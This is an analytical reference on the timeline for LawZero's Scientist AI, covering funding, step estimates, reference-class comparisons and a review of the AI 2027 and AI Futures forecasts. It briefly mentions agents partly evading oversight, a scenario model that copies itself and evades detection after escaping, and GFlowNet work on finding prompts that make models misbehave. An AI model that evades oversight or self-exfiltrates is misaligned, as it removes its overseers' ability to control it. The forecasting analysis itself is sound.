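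LawZero's computing power is growing by an unknown amount. On July 27, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources, but did not specify the amount. In September, LawZero (2026) said it would establish a dedicated computing facility in Canada with Hypertec and 5C. It did not give the facility's size or opening date.

### What C$300 million can buy

The September commitment from Canada and Germany is for "up to" C$300 million, so the total could be lower, although BetaKit described the money as secured. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to the Polish news channel TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. The German share is worth slightly more than C$160 million, which would bring the total to a little over C$300 million, presumably because of rounding or exchange rates.

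LawZero doesn't say how many years the money covers. It would come to C$100 million a year over three years, but only C$30 million a year over ten.

The planned staff would use up a good part of the C$300 million. If each employee costs C$250,000 a year, including office space and benefits, then employing 100 people in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in each of the next two would cost C$225 million and leave C$75 million for everything else. Staying at 100 people for all four years would cost C$100 million and leave C$200 million. LawZero can therefore afford a large team or a large computer, but not both for long.

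Neither choice would pay for version C, which Bengio told 80,000 Hours would take billions. His estimate is in line with Epoch AI's 2024 projection that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion US dollars by 2027 if their cost kept growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year.

C$300 million is a little over US$200 million. If a frontier run now costs US$2 billion, the whole commitment would cover a tenth of one. At 2.4-fold growth a year, the largest runs cost US$200 million about

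ln(10) / ln(2.4) ≈ 2.6

years ago. So if LawZero spent everything on a single run and nothing on staff, it could match the spending on the best models of early 2024. It would get a better model than those for its money, because chips and training methods have improved since then, but not one at frontier scale.

Money probably isn't the main obstacle for A and B. Bengio said in April, before the government commitment, that hundreds of millions would be "peanuts" compared with the leading companies' budgets but enough for a proof of concept.

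### How long each remaining step could take

The durations in this table are this reference's estimates, and LawZero has not endorsed them. Each step has roughly a one in ten chance of taking less time than the "low" estimate and a one in ten chance of taking more time than the "high" estimate.

| Step | Low (months) | Middle (months) | High (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software to contextualize the data | 3 | 6 | 18 |
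| Train and test a small model from scratch | 4 | 9 | 24 |
| Convert an existing model and try it as a guardrail | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| Raise billions of dollars | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Obtain a large enough cluster of chips | 1 | 9 | 24 |
| Carry out the frontier-scale run | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Build the agentic version | 3 | 12 | 36 |

A rough version of the rewriting software could be quick to build, because existing language models can do much of the labelling. Bengio is also "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors among the verified facts won't matter much. The high figure allows for errors that aren't random. If the software regularly mistakes the narrator of a novel for a witness, or labels a confident textbook claim "X is true", the network would learn that the factual syntax means something like "a respectable source said so". The team might notice only after training a model on the data.

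Training the small model takes weeks at most, so nearly all of the nine months is for repeated runs and comparisons. In the bad case, the model is honest but less capable than its ordinary counterpart. The team then has to find out whether the data, the explainer or the objective is the cause, and testing each possibility takes another run.

In the guardrail trial, testing takes much longer than fine-tuning. If the guardrail catches all 300 harmful actions in a test, the testers can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of actions of that kind. To be as confident that it misses fewer than 0.1%, they need about 3,000 cases without a miss. Someone has to invent or collect these cases, and they have to resemble what real agents do. LawZero also needs a company willing to let an outsider's software block its agents, and Bengio says the leading companies have no attention to spare.

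The recent government commitment is the best guide to how long raising the money takes. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) dates the two countries' declaration on AI to February 14, 2026. That month, The Logic reported that LawZero couldn't yet say how much it was seeking from Ottawa. The commitment followed seven months later. Assuming that LawZero can raise about ten times as much in twelve months is therefore rather generous to it.

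Encouragingly, the two governments committed this money based on a theory, before LawZero had shown that a model trained in this way works. If more governments are willing to do that, fundraising needn't wait for version B. But Bengio's preferred sponsor is a coalition of perhaps ten governments bound by a verifiable treaty, because he doesn't want any single government or company to control the most advanced AI. That is a good reason to prefer a coalition, but it is probably the slowest way to raise the money. The fastest would be for one large company to decide to try the method, which is what the low figure of three months assumes.

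A large AI company already has the chips for a cluster and only has to reassign them. A new coalition might have to find a site and an electricity supply, then wait for the chips to arrive.

Before the frontier-scale run, the team would train a series of increasingly large models, check that the results improve as expected, and fix whatever breaks, because it would be unwise to go straight from 10 billion parameters to frontier scale with a new objective. Most of the twelve months for this stage in the middle estimate is for these trial runs and for safety tests afterwards.

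The simple agent design, in which auditable software queries the predictor about each possible action, might take only a few months once C exists. The more ambitious design trains one network to choose actions and predict harm, which could require another frontier-scale run and a new theorem. The existing theorem took about two years from the first intuitions, so the run and the new theorem could plausibly take three years together. An agent also needs practical skill. Wiblin pointed out that a year or two earlier, very knowledgeable models still struggled to navigate a web page. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without reinforcement learning. This seems plausible, but no published experiment with Scientist AI supports it yet.

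### Which steps can overlap

LawZero can develop the small model and the guardrail at the same time, starting both on the first batch of rewritten data while it is still improving the software. This overlap might save three months.

Fundraising can begin during the small-scale tests, and the team can do medium-sized trial runs on rented chips while it waits for the cluster. That might take another nine months off the time to C. Working on a small agent throughout could take six months off the time to D.

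The frontier-scale run can't begin until someone funds it. Companies and investors will mostly want to see good results from A or B first, so those early experiments are on the critical path to C even though C reuses none of their parameters.

### A range for each version

It would be a mistake to add up the middle figures. A step can overrun by far more than it can finish early: raising the money might take 24 months longer than the middle estimate but at most 12 months less. A standard approximation for the average duration is

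0.3 × low + 0.4 × middle + 0.3 × high.

This gives 0.9 + 4.8 + 10.8 = 16.5 months for the fundraising, compared with a middle estimate of 12. The averages for the five steps that lead to C add up to 62 months, and overlap between the steps reduces this to about 50.

The steps aren't independent, because a disappointing small model would delay the fundraising and perhaps the cluster too. If they were independent, the same approximation would give the total for C a standard deviation of about 20 months, and C would have roughly an 80% chance of arriving between 24 and 76 months from now. Since one delay can cause others, it makes sense to raise the high figure, here to 84 months.

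Similar calculations for A, B and D, rounded in the same way, give the following ranges, which are again this reference's own estimates.

| Version | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the fine-tuned guardrail | 6 months (April 2027) | 15 months (January 2028) | 30 months (April 2029) |
| B, the small demonstration | 6 months (April 2027) | 18 months (April 2028) | 36 months (October 2029) |
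| C, the frontier-scale predictor | 24 months (October 2028) | 48 months (October 2030) | 84 months (October 2033) |
| D, the agent | 30 months (April 2029) | 60 months (October 2031) | 108 months (October 2035) |

The middle date for A falls just after the year LawZero plans to demonstrate its first products, which leaves little time between a demonstration and a guardrail that a company can use. A longer trial would move the date back by several months.

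The dates for C depend heavily on who builds it. A large company that adopted the method and used its own chips would not need to raise money or acquire a cluster, which would reduce the middle estimate from 48 months to about 32, or June 2029. Extra hiring at LawZero would save less time than this, however many people it hired.

The ranges for C and D also assume that somebody eventually pays for the work. The 10% chance of exceeding the high figure covers slow fundraising, but not the possibility that every company and government refuses to fund it. Someone who thinks that refusal is more likely than not has no median date for C or D, because they see a greater than 50% chance that nobody ever builds either version.

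## Checking the estimate against earlier machine-learning programmes

The step-by-step estimate gave a middle date of January 2028 for the fine-tuned guardrail (version A) and October 2030 for the frontier-scale predictor (version C). Estimates of this kind are usually too early, because people assume each step will go roughly to plan and leave out delays they haven't foreseen. Reference-class forecasting avoids this by basing the estimate on how long similar projects took, rather than on the individual steps.

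### The outside view

Reference class forecasting builds on the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, describes three steps: find a class of similar past projects, work out how their results were distributed, and place the new project in that distribution. He calls this the outside view and contrasts it with the inside view, which is a forecast made from the project's own details. The forecaster moves the inside estimate towards the class average and widens its range.

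Kahneman's own example is a team he belonged to in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum. The members guessed they would need 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had taken from the same stage. He said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

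People make the same mistake on small tasks. The essay *Planning Fallacy* describes a study in which Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline. They finished one day before it, as they said they had with similar work in the past.

Flyvbjerg separates two causes of bad forecasts: honest optimism and deliberate understatement by people competing for funds. Bengio has admitted to optimism. Nothing suggests that LawZero has deliberately understated anything, but it competes for funds. The outside view helps with both causes because it doesn't use the planner's dates. It also helps when an outsider who draws up a table of steps is too optimistic.

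Flyvbjerg concedes that reference-class forecasting works less well for new technologies, because good precedents are hard to find. A handful of famous cases may also not be a proper reference class. Collins reports in *The outside view* that Lovallo and colleagues compared an outside view with a few analogies the decision-maker already knew, and that the outside view did better for private equity investments. The six cases below are somewhere between a reference class and a few familiar analogies, so they can correct the estimate but shouldn't replace it.

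### Six programmes and their dates

Each programme's development time starts with the first paper that set out the method. A working demonstration is the first result that gave other researchers good reason to think the method could compete on a hard task. Large-scale use begins when a company offers ordinary customers a product or model built on the method. Dating either end point takes some judgement.

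Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, in June 2017. OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in May 2020 that a very large transformer could do many tasks after seeing a few examples, and brought transformers to the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. The development time depends a lot on the choice of end point, since Google was already using a transformer in its search engine in October 2019, 2.3 years after the paper.

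Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise a little at a time. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed them in March 2015. Ho and colleagues made the method competitive with the best image generators in June 2020, and Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022.

In learning from human preferences, people compare pairs of a model's outputs, and researchers train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Christiano and colleagues applied this method to Atari games and simulated robots in June 2017. In September 2020 OpenAI used it to train a model whose summaries people preferred to ones written by humans. In January 2022 InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned this way, became the default model for OpenAI's paying developers.

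State-space models read a text while keeping a running summary of fixed size, which reduces the computation needed for long texts. This line of work began with a paper by Gu and colleagues in August 2020. Mamba, a state-space language model, matched transformers of similar size in December 2023, 40 months later. AI21 Labs released Jamba, a hybrid of the two designs, in March 2024, 43 months after the first paper. Counting from the better-known S4 paper of October 2021 would shorten both durations by 14 months.

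*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021), by Bengio's group, introduced GFlowNets and used them to design molecules. In October 2023, Hu, Bengio and others published a demonstration of GFlowNets on language models, which is the use that matters for Scientist AI. No widely used product is known to depend on GFlowNets.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed joint-embedding world models in June 2022. Such a model predicts an abstract summary of what is missing from a scene rather than every pixel. In June 2025 Meta's V-JEPA 2 used the idea to plan a robot arm's movements in laboratories that weren't in its training data. This method isn't used at large scale yet either.

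| Programme | First paper | Working demonstration | Years to demonstration | Large-scale use | Years to large-scale use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | May 2020 (GPT-3) | 2.9 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 5.4 |
| Diffusion models | March 2015 | June 2020 (Ho and colleagues) | 5.3 | August 2022 (Stable Diffusion) | 7.4 |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | September 2020 (summaries) | 3.3 | January 2022 (InstructGPT) | 4.6 |
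| State-space models | August 2020 | December 2023 (Mamba) | 3.3 | March 2024 (Jamba) | 3.6 |
| GFlowNets | June 2021 | October 2023 (language models) | 2.3 | None known by October 2026 | More than 5.3 |
| Joint-embedding world models | June 2022 | June 2025 (V-JEPA 2) | 3.0 | None known by October 2026 | More than 4.3 |

The median time to a demonstration is 3.1 years. The median time to large-scale use is 5.0 years for the four programmes that reached it, but this excludes the other two, which have already gone a long time without reaching it.

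Statisticians count each unfinished case for as long as it has been observed. Jamba finishes at 43 months, leaving 5/6 of the programmes unfinished. World models drop out of the count at 52 months, because their outcome after that is unknown. Preference learning, one of the four remaining programmes, finishes at 55 months, which reduces the unfinished share to 5/6 × 3/4 = 5/8. GFlowNets drop out at 64 months, and the transformer, one of the last two, finishes at 65, which halves the share to 5/16. The share is now below a half for the first time, so the corrected median is 65 months, or 5.4 years.

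### When the Scientist AI clock started

The start date used here is February 2025, when the paper that set out the proposal appeared, although Bengio was already using the name "Scientist AI" in a blog post a year earlier. Adding the two medians to that date gives a working demonstration in about April 2028 and large-scale use in July 2030. The step-by-step estimate gave April 2028 for the small demonstration (version B) and October 2030 for version C, so the two methods agree to within three months.

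This agreement is partly luck, and February 2025 is a generous start date. The curriculum expert had to think of other teams at the same stage as his own, but most programmes in the table were further along at their start dates than Scientist AI was. The transformer paper reported a translation system that beat its rivals, and the first papers on preference learning and GFlowNets also had trained models that worked. The Scientist AI paper of February 2025 was a proposal, and even the July 2026 paper has no trained predictor. Only LeCun's programme began similarly, with a 2022 paper that proposed an approach without experiments. It took three years to reach a demonstration and still has no product.

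If we count from July 2026 instead, the demonstration moves to about September 2029 and large-scale use to December 2031. A fair choice probably lies between the two start dates. LawZero has been working on the problem since its launch in June 2025, and Bengio for longer, so some of the work before July 2026 must count towards the development time.

### Which programmes resemble Scientist AI

Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting: an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023) quotes a podcast interview in which Kahneman says Flyvbjerg would probably advise using more than one reference class and thinking harder if they disagree. The six programmes divide naturally into two groups, since the transformer and state-space models changed the network's architecture and the other four changed what the network learns to do.

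Scientist AI belongs with the four new training objectives. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that it "only requires changing the training objective and the way the data is processed", and that it works with any architecture. New objectives and new architectures both took a median of 3.1 years to reach a demonstration, but they differ in the time to large-scale use. Both architectures reached it, in 3.6 and 5.4 years. Only two of the four objectives have, and the same correction for unfinished cases gives a median of 7.4 years. That median is simply the time diffusion models took, so it is weak evidence, but it makes sense that new objectives would take longer. Developers can use a new architecture to make a cheaper or better version of something they already sell, whereas a new objective changes what the model does, so its adoption depends on whether anyone wants that change.

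Preference learning is the most hopeful precedent for LawZero. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning an existing model with a new objective and new data, and version A uses the same approach. Bengio says his objective is close to the one companies already use in pretraining, which he says is easier than reinforcement learning and works better. If he is right, LawZero should have less trouble with the training itself than OpenAI had with preference learning.

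But preference learning produced an improvement that was easy to see, an advantage Scientist AI may lack. People preferred the outputs of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size, so OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to release InstructGPT. An honest guardrail's main benefit is preventing accidents, which is harder to demonstrate. Even the banks and armies that Bengio hopes to win over will therefore take longer to convince than someone comparing two chatbot answers.

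OpenAI also knew it could get the data it needed by paying people to compare outputs. LawZero still needs a finished algorithm for contextualizing its data. None of the six programmes had to solve a problem like that before it could train its first full model.

Bengio and colleagues also list the efficient approximation of the Bayesian posterior among their open problems, and GFlowNets are the closest precedent. Turning scores into probabilities requires dividing each score by the sum of all of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, so nobody can compute the sum. *PowerFlow* (2026) gives this as the reason for using a GFlowNet, which learns to sample from the right distribution without computing the sum.

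Scientist AI's predictor avoids part of the problem, because a single statement is either true or false and the two probabilities only have to add up to one. The explainer still has the problem, because it must propose useful sets of hidden causes from an enormous number of possible sets. If it keeps missing the important ones, the final probability will be wrong however accurate the predictor is on the rest.

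GFlowNets have a mixed record on this kind of problem. *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists successful applications to molecules, biological sequences, evolutionary trees and the fine-tuning of language models, and a long series of attempts to make training need fewer samples. *GFlowPO* (2026) adds work on mathematical reasoning and on finding prompts that make models misbehave. The method clearly works, and researchers keep finding uses for it, but after five years it is still mostly a research tool. Because GFlowNets came from the same scientist as Scientist AI, and from the same interest in posteriors, their record should count for more than the transformer's in estimating when companies will use Scientist AI.

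The best precedent depends on the version. Preference learning seems closest to version A. The slower cases are more relevant to version C, which needs the rewriting software and the explainer to work at full scale.

### Programmes that never finish

Tables like this one are prone to survivorship bias because they list methods people have heard of, and those are mostly methods that worked. In October 2017 Hinton and two colleagues published a method of recognising objects with what they called capsule networks. It attracted a great deal of attention but never came into wide use. Nobody announced that work on it had ended, so there is no end date from which to calculate a duration for the average. The same is true of hundreds of less famous methods.

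Leaving out failed programmes makes the estimate of the typical duration too short. Suppose 40% of programmes fail, as in Kahneman's story. Then half of all programmes have finished only when five in six of the eventual successes have (0.5 / 0.6). If the successful curriculum teams' durations were spread evenly between seven and ten years, their median was 8.5 years, but it took 9.5 years for half of all the teams to finish. If more than half of programmes fail, there is no median duration for all programmes, because fewer than half ever finish.

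It is clearer to keep the two questions apart:

P(ready by a date) = P(it ever works) × P(ready by that date, if it ever works).

If version C has a 60% chance of ever working, and a 50% chance of being ready by 2031 if it does, the chance that it is ready by 2031 is 30%. The durations in the table help estimate the 50% figure, but they provide almost no evidence about whether Scientist AI will ever work, and six well-known programmes are a bad sample for estimating that chance.

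A weak result is also more likely than a clear failure, since the curriculum team did finish. LawZero could well produce a guardrail that runs and catches some harmful actions but isn't good enough for anyone to prefer it to their existing monitors.

### Whether the old durations are too long for today

Factors other than the method itself account for much of the time in the table. When Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, there was no large language model worth fine-tuning. GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, and InstructGPT became the default just 20 months later. For several years, few people worked on diffusion models, while most researchers in the field preferred a rival method. LawZero has strong open-weight models to start from and a staff whose main job is Scientist AI, so it shouldn't lose years to either problem.

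Twenty months is still too short an estimate for version A, because OpenAI had already worked on preference learning for three years when GPT-3 came out and had tried it on smaller language models. LawZero has large models but does not yet have a tested method. The preference-learning case therefore suggests a date for version A between June 2028 (20 months from October 2026) and September 2029 (the full 4.6 years from February 2025).

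If modern computing power and tools made research programmes much faster, the newer programmes should have taken much less time. The three that began in 2020 or later took 2.9 years on average to reach a demonstration, compared with 3.8 for the three that began earlier. But most of the difference comes from diffusion models, without which the older programmes averaged 3.1 years. The comparison also favours recent programmes, because one that began in 2022 and needs six years can't have an end date yet. The newer programmes look slower, if anything, to reach large-scale use, since two of the three haven't reached it.

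All six programmes began before AI systems could do much of a programmer's work, so they can't show how much those systems will help LawZero. They do suggest that most of the time went on waiting for a good idea, a strong enough base model or a reason for customers to care, rather than on coding. Cost is also a bigger problem for Version C than it was for the older programmes. A full-scale test now costs billions, whereas OpenAI could try preference learning on its best model for a small fraction of what the model had cost.

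### Combining the two estimates

Flyvbjerg's advice to move the inside estimate towards the class average leaves open how far to move it. With only six cases, chosen partly because they are famous, equal weight for the two views seems about right:

combined = ½ × inside estimate + ½ × outside estimate.

For version A, the inside estimate is 15 months from October 2026. The outside estimate, from the preference-learning case, is 20 to 35 months, with a midpoint of about 27. Weighting the two equally gives 21 months, or July 2028. Giving the outside estimate only a quarter of the weight gives 18 months.

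For version B, the inside view gives 18 months. The outside view gives 18 or 35 months, depending on whether the clock starts in February 2025 or July 2026. The average of those two figures, combined with the inside view, gives 22 months, or August 2028. For version C, the outside view gives 45 or 62 months and the inside view gives 48, which combine to about 51 months, or January 2031. Version D, the agent, has no good precedent among the six earlier programmes, and Bengio says it "might take more years than months". Because D follows C, its estimate also moves three months later, to January 2032.

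The middle dates for A and B therefore move back by six and four months respectively. This is less than one might expect from the curriculum story, mainly because the averages in the step-by-step estimate already included high figures that allowed for a lot of trouble.

The late ends of the ranges for versions A and B need to move later. The step-by-step estimate's high date for A is April 2029, but if A took as long as preference learning did, counted from July 2026, it would reach large-scale use in February 2031. Moving the late end halfway between these dates gives March 2030. The high date for B, October 2029, came from the same kind of reasoning about steps, but a demonstration as slow as the one for diffusion models would come in October 2031. Moving halfway again gives October 2030. The high date for C can stay at October 2033, because the slowest finished programme, counted from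 July 2026, would put it only two months later. The early ends can also stay where they are, because the fastest demonstration in the table, counted from February 2025, would come in June 2027, two months after the earliest date for B.

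## Taking a danger date from AI 2027 and other forecasts

Agents already have severe cyber capability and can partly evade oversight, so forecasts matter most for the two dangers still ahead, the automation of AI research and superintelligence. The best-known early dates for both come from the AI 2027 scenario. People often quote these dates as if its authors had been sure of them.

### The scenario and its dates

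The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025) is a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI to speed up its own AI research. It has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which people slow it down. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the lead author. His four co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

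The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) reports that Kokotajlo's main milestones start with a superhuman coder in early 2027 "if current trends hold". Some earlier events in the scenario also matter for Scientist AI.

| Date in the scenario | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 is a good hacker and could help terrorists design biological weapons |
| Early 2026 | AI assistants speed up OpenBrain's progress on algorithms by 50% |
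| January 2027 | Agent-2 could break into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped |
| March 2027 | Superhuman coder |
| August 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| November 2027 | Superintelligent AI researcher |
| December 2027 | Artificial superintelligence |

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a superhuman coder as an AI that a company could run as 30 agents for each of its research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. A superhuman AI researcher can also decide which experiments are worth running, a skill called research taste. The AI Futures Project's *Takeoff Forecast* defines artificial superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

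AI 2027 takes only nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, because each new AI speeds up the research that leads to the next. For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help, then shortens that time to account for the help. If a step would take people four years and AI made the research eight times faster, the step would take six months. AI 2027 gives the nine-month pace as roughly a median guess, but says the real pace could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster.

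In AI 2027, the year 2027 was the authors' mode (the single year they thought most likely), not their median (the date by which they thought the event had a 50% chance of having happened). The two can be far apart. For example, if a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, each of the next four years 15%, and later years the remaining 20%, the mode is 2027 but the median is the end of 2029.

Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that AI 2027's timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The same post criticizes The Guardian and other newspapers for comparing the old modal year with the new medians, which exaggerated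 how much the forecasters had changed their minds. A critic of Scientist AI who uses December 2027 as the date of superintelligence makes a similar mistake, because even in April 2025 neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland gave superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by then.

### How the 2025 model arrived at a date

Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic built two models of when a leading company would have a superhuman coder internally, which could be some time before the public heard about it. Both models draw on the task horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research group METR had measured a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate for the best public model in March 2025.

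The simpler model is based on how many times the horizon has to double. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's kind of task. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times longer than 15 minutes, or about 16.3 doublings. Jurkovic put the required horizon at a month and a half, which takes about ten doublings. Both assumed that the horizon was then doubling every 4.5 months.

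If every doubling takes equally long, AI meets Lifland's requirement after 73 months, in April 2031, and Jurkovic's after 45, in December 2028. They also gave a 40–45% chance of superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. That would move Lifland's date to April 2028 and Jurkovic's to August 2027. The model adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one because companies have better AI internally than they sell, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with the research. A simulation repeatedly draws each input at random from its range to produce a spread of dates.

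The second model starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to match the best humans in about 2026. It then adds the time needed to get from tidy test problems to real work at an AI company. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps, such as handling huge codebases and working without feedback, add up to about 42 months at the 2024 pace of progress. The estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company that also took part, add up to about 75 months. They disagreed most about feedback, for which Lifland allowed 6 months and FutureSearch about 18. FutureSearch's caution seems reasonable here, because an AI can learn from a benchmark whether it has succeeded, while a manager may only notice months later that it built the wrong thing.

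Forecasts for a superhuman coder varied widely in April 2025. Lifland's simpler model gave a median of 2027, and his second model gave 2028. His overall forecast was 2030 because he thought the models probably left something out, and his 80% range ran from 2026 to after 2050. Jurkovic's overall median was 2028, and FutureSearch's was 2033. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, FutureSearch says it added about a year to its model's date, mainly because governments might intervene, companies might stumble, and companies might not make such a coder their first priority.

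### titotal's criticism and the authors' reply

The pseudonymous writer titotal published the main criticism of these models in June 2025. Much of it concerned the superexponential curve, which titotal thought had too little support in theory or data.

The mathematics shows why the curve matters so much. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then even infinitely many doublings take only

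4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The horizon therefore becomes infinite in December 2028, whatever horizon a superhuman coder needs. The forecast depends mostly on the assumed curve and barely on how good AI is today. If the best AI in March 2025 had managed only one-second tasks instead of 15-minute ones, Lifland's requirement would be met just five months later. With ordinary exponential growth, the same change would delay it by 44 months.

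AI 2027 argues for a curve of this kind by predicting that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length. A time horizon that doubles at fixed intervals would never reach that point. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who insists on a plain exponential needs another account of what a horizon means. This is a good argument that the curve must steepen at some point, but it gives no reason to think that the steepening had begun by 2025 or that 10% per doubling is the right amount.

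titotal also objected to the way the second model used RE-Bench, where the authors had to guess the highest possible score before fitting a curve. The authors replied that a guess was better than no fit. They agreed that titotal had found an inconsistency between the RE-Bench forecast and the horizon forecast, and that it might be better to leave RE-Bench out. They dropped one of their arguments for superexponential growth. They also apologised for a graph on social media that didn't represent the model's typical path to a superhuman coder in March 2027.

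Lifland had already changed the models in May after other feedback, which moved their medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. The authors later disclosed a programming error that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed-up at the halfway point was 3.06 times instead of 1.87. Correcting the error moved the median by about nine months.

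The criticism did more damage to the model than to the forecast. Lifland had set his own median at 2030 because he didn't fully trust the model, and he stands by that adjustment.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both models. It forecasts the arrival of an automated coder, which can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Using 5% of the company's computing power, such AIs would have to be as productive as its human coders would be without any AI. This milestone comes somewhat before the superhuman coder because it doesn't require AIs to be 30 times faster than the best engineer.

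The model uses effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new algorithm halves the computing power needed for the same result, effective compute doubles. The forecasters choose the task horizon they think an automated coder needs, then use the past relation between horizon and effective compute to estimate the effective compute required. The model then simulates growth in chips, researchers and AI assistance, and the automated coder arrives when effective compute reaches the required level. A shortage of chips delays that date, and useful AI assistants bring it forward.

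After that, the model tracks research taste. An automated coder makes experiments quicker to program, but somebody still has to choose them, and the supply of chips to run them is limited. Progress is fastest if each improvement in research taste makes the next one easier to find. With Lifland's median inputs, research taste alone doesn't produce this effect, though it does in 38% of the simulations.

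With Lifland's median inputs, the new model moved the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years come from predicting less help from AI before full automation, partly because the old model left out the increasing difficulty of making discoveries. Slower growth in chips and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and revised inputs each add about a year.

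The forecasters say these modelling changes affected their views more than new evidence about AI did. A future correction to the model could therefore move the date by years in either direction, even if AI progresses as expected.

Kokotajlo also tried the new model with ordinary exponential growth in the task horizon, keeping his other inputs the same. This delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which he thought might describe recent progress, the predicted date was 2030. titotal's objection therefore still applied to the new model, though faster doublings made it less important.

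### How the medians moved in 2026

In the spring, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Lifland's December post had given mid-2032, so his median moved forward by between a year and a half and two years, depending on which earlier date is used.

The main reason was that task horizons had grown faster than expected. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Claude model had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone moves the forecast about six months earlier. The lower requirement may well be right, but it is a judgement about what the milestone requires,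 which METR's data can't test.

The August update from the AI Futures Project changed the dates only slightly and the method a good deal. The authors no longer rely on task horizons alone. Their favourite measure is now coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that

months to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)).

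Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. This gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months from August 2026, which is May 2028. In the full model, growth speeds up as AI takes over more of the work, so the date is earlier. Kokotajlo's forecast page for this method has a median of October 2027 and an 80% range from November 2026 to May 2031, as quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post.

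Nobody knows the present uplift very well. Anthropic's employees estimated an uplift of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026, which would bring the simple formula's date forward to September 2027. METR found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in an experiment, although it thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, would move the date to the spring of 2030, more than two and a half years later than the date based on Anthropic's survey.

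A commenter on the post objected that AI can't replace programmers, however much it speeds them up, if it still needs one to plan the work and notice mistakes. The reply was that AI is gradually taking over more of the job, so the speed-up is a fair measure of how much remains. That reasoning holds if the remaining tasks are harder versions of the ones AI already does. But if a few need a different skill, such as knowing what the company wants, uplift could reach 20 while the company still needs some of its engineers.

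The other two methods extrapolate task horizons and AI companies' revenue. All three gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they admit they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his inputs. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, but much weaker evidence than if three independent groups had reached them.

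Comparing the AI 2027 scenario with actual events gives another estimate. In August, Kokotajlo and his coauthors judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, up from roughly 65% in April. Their predictions were accurate on coding but less so elsewhere, since China's government hasn't merged the country's AI projects, which the scenario predicted would happen by mid-2026. They expect an automated coder in mid-2027 if progress runs at 75% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo expects one in early 2028 if it runs at 60%.

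These calculations imply that the scenario's automated coder arrives about 20 months after publication, near the end of 2026. At 90% of the scenario's pace, it would arrive in February 2027, and at 70%, in about September 2027. These dates assume that progress from now until the automated coder will keep the same relative pace as the easier progress so far.

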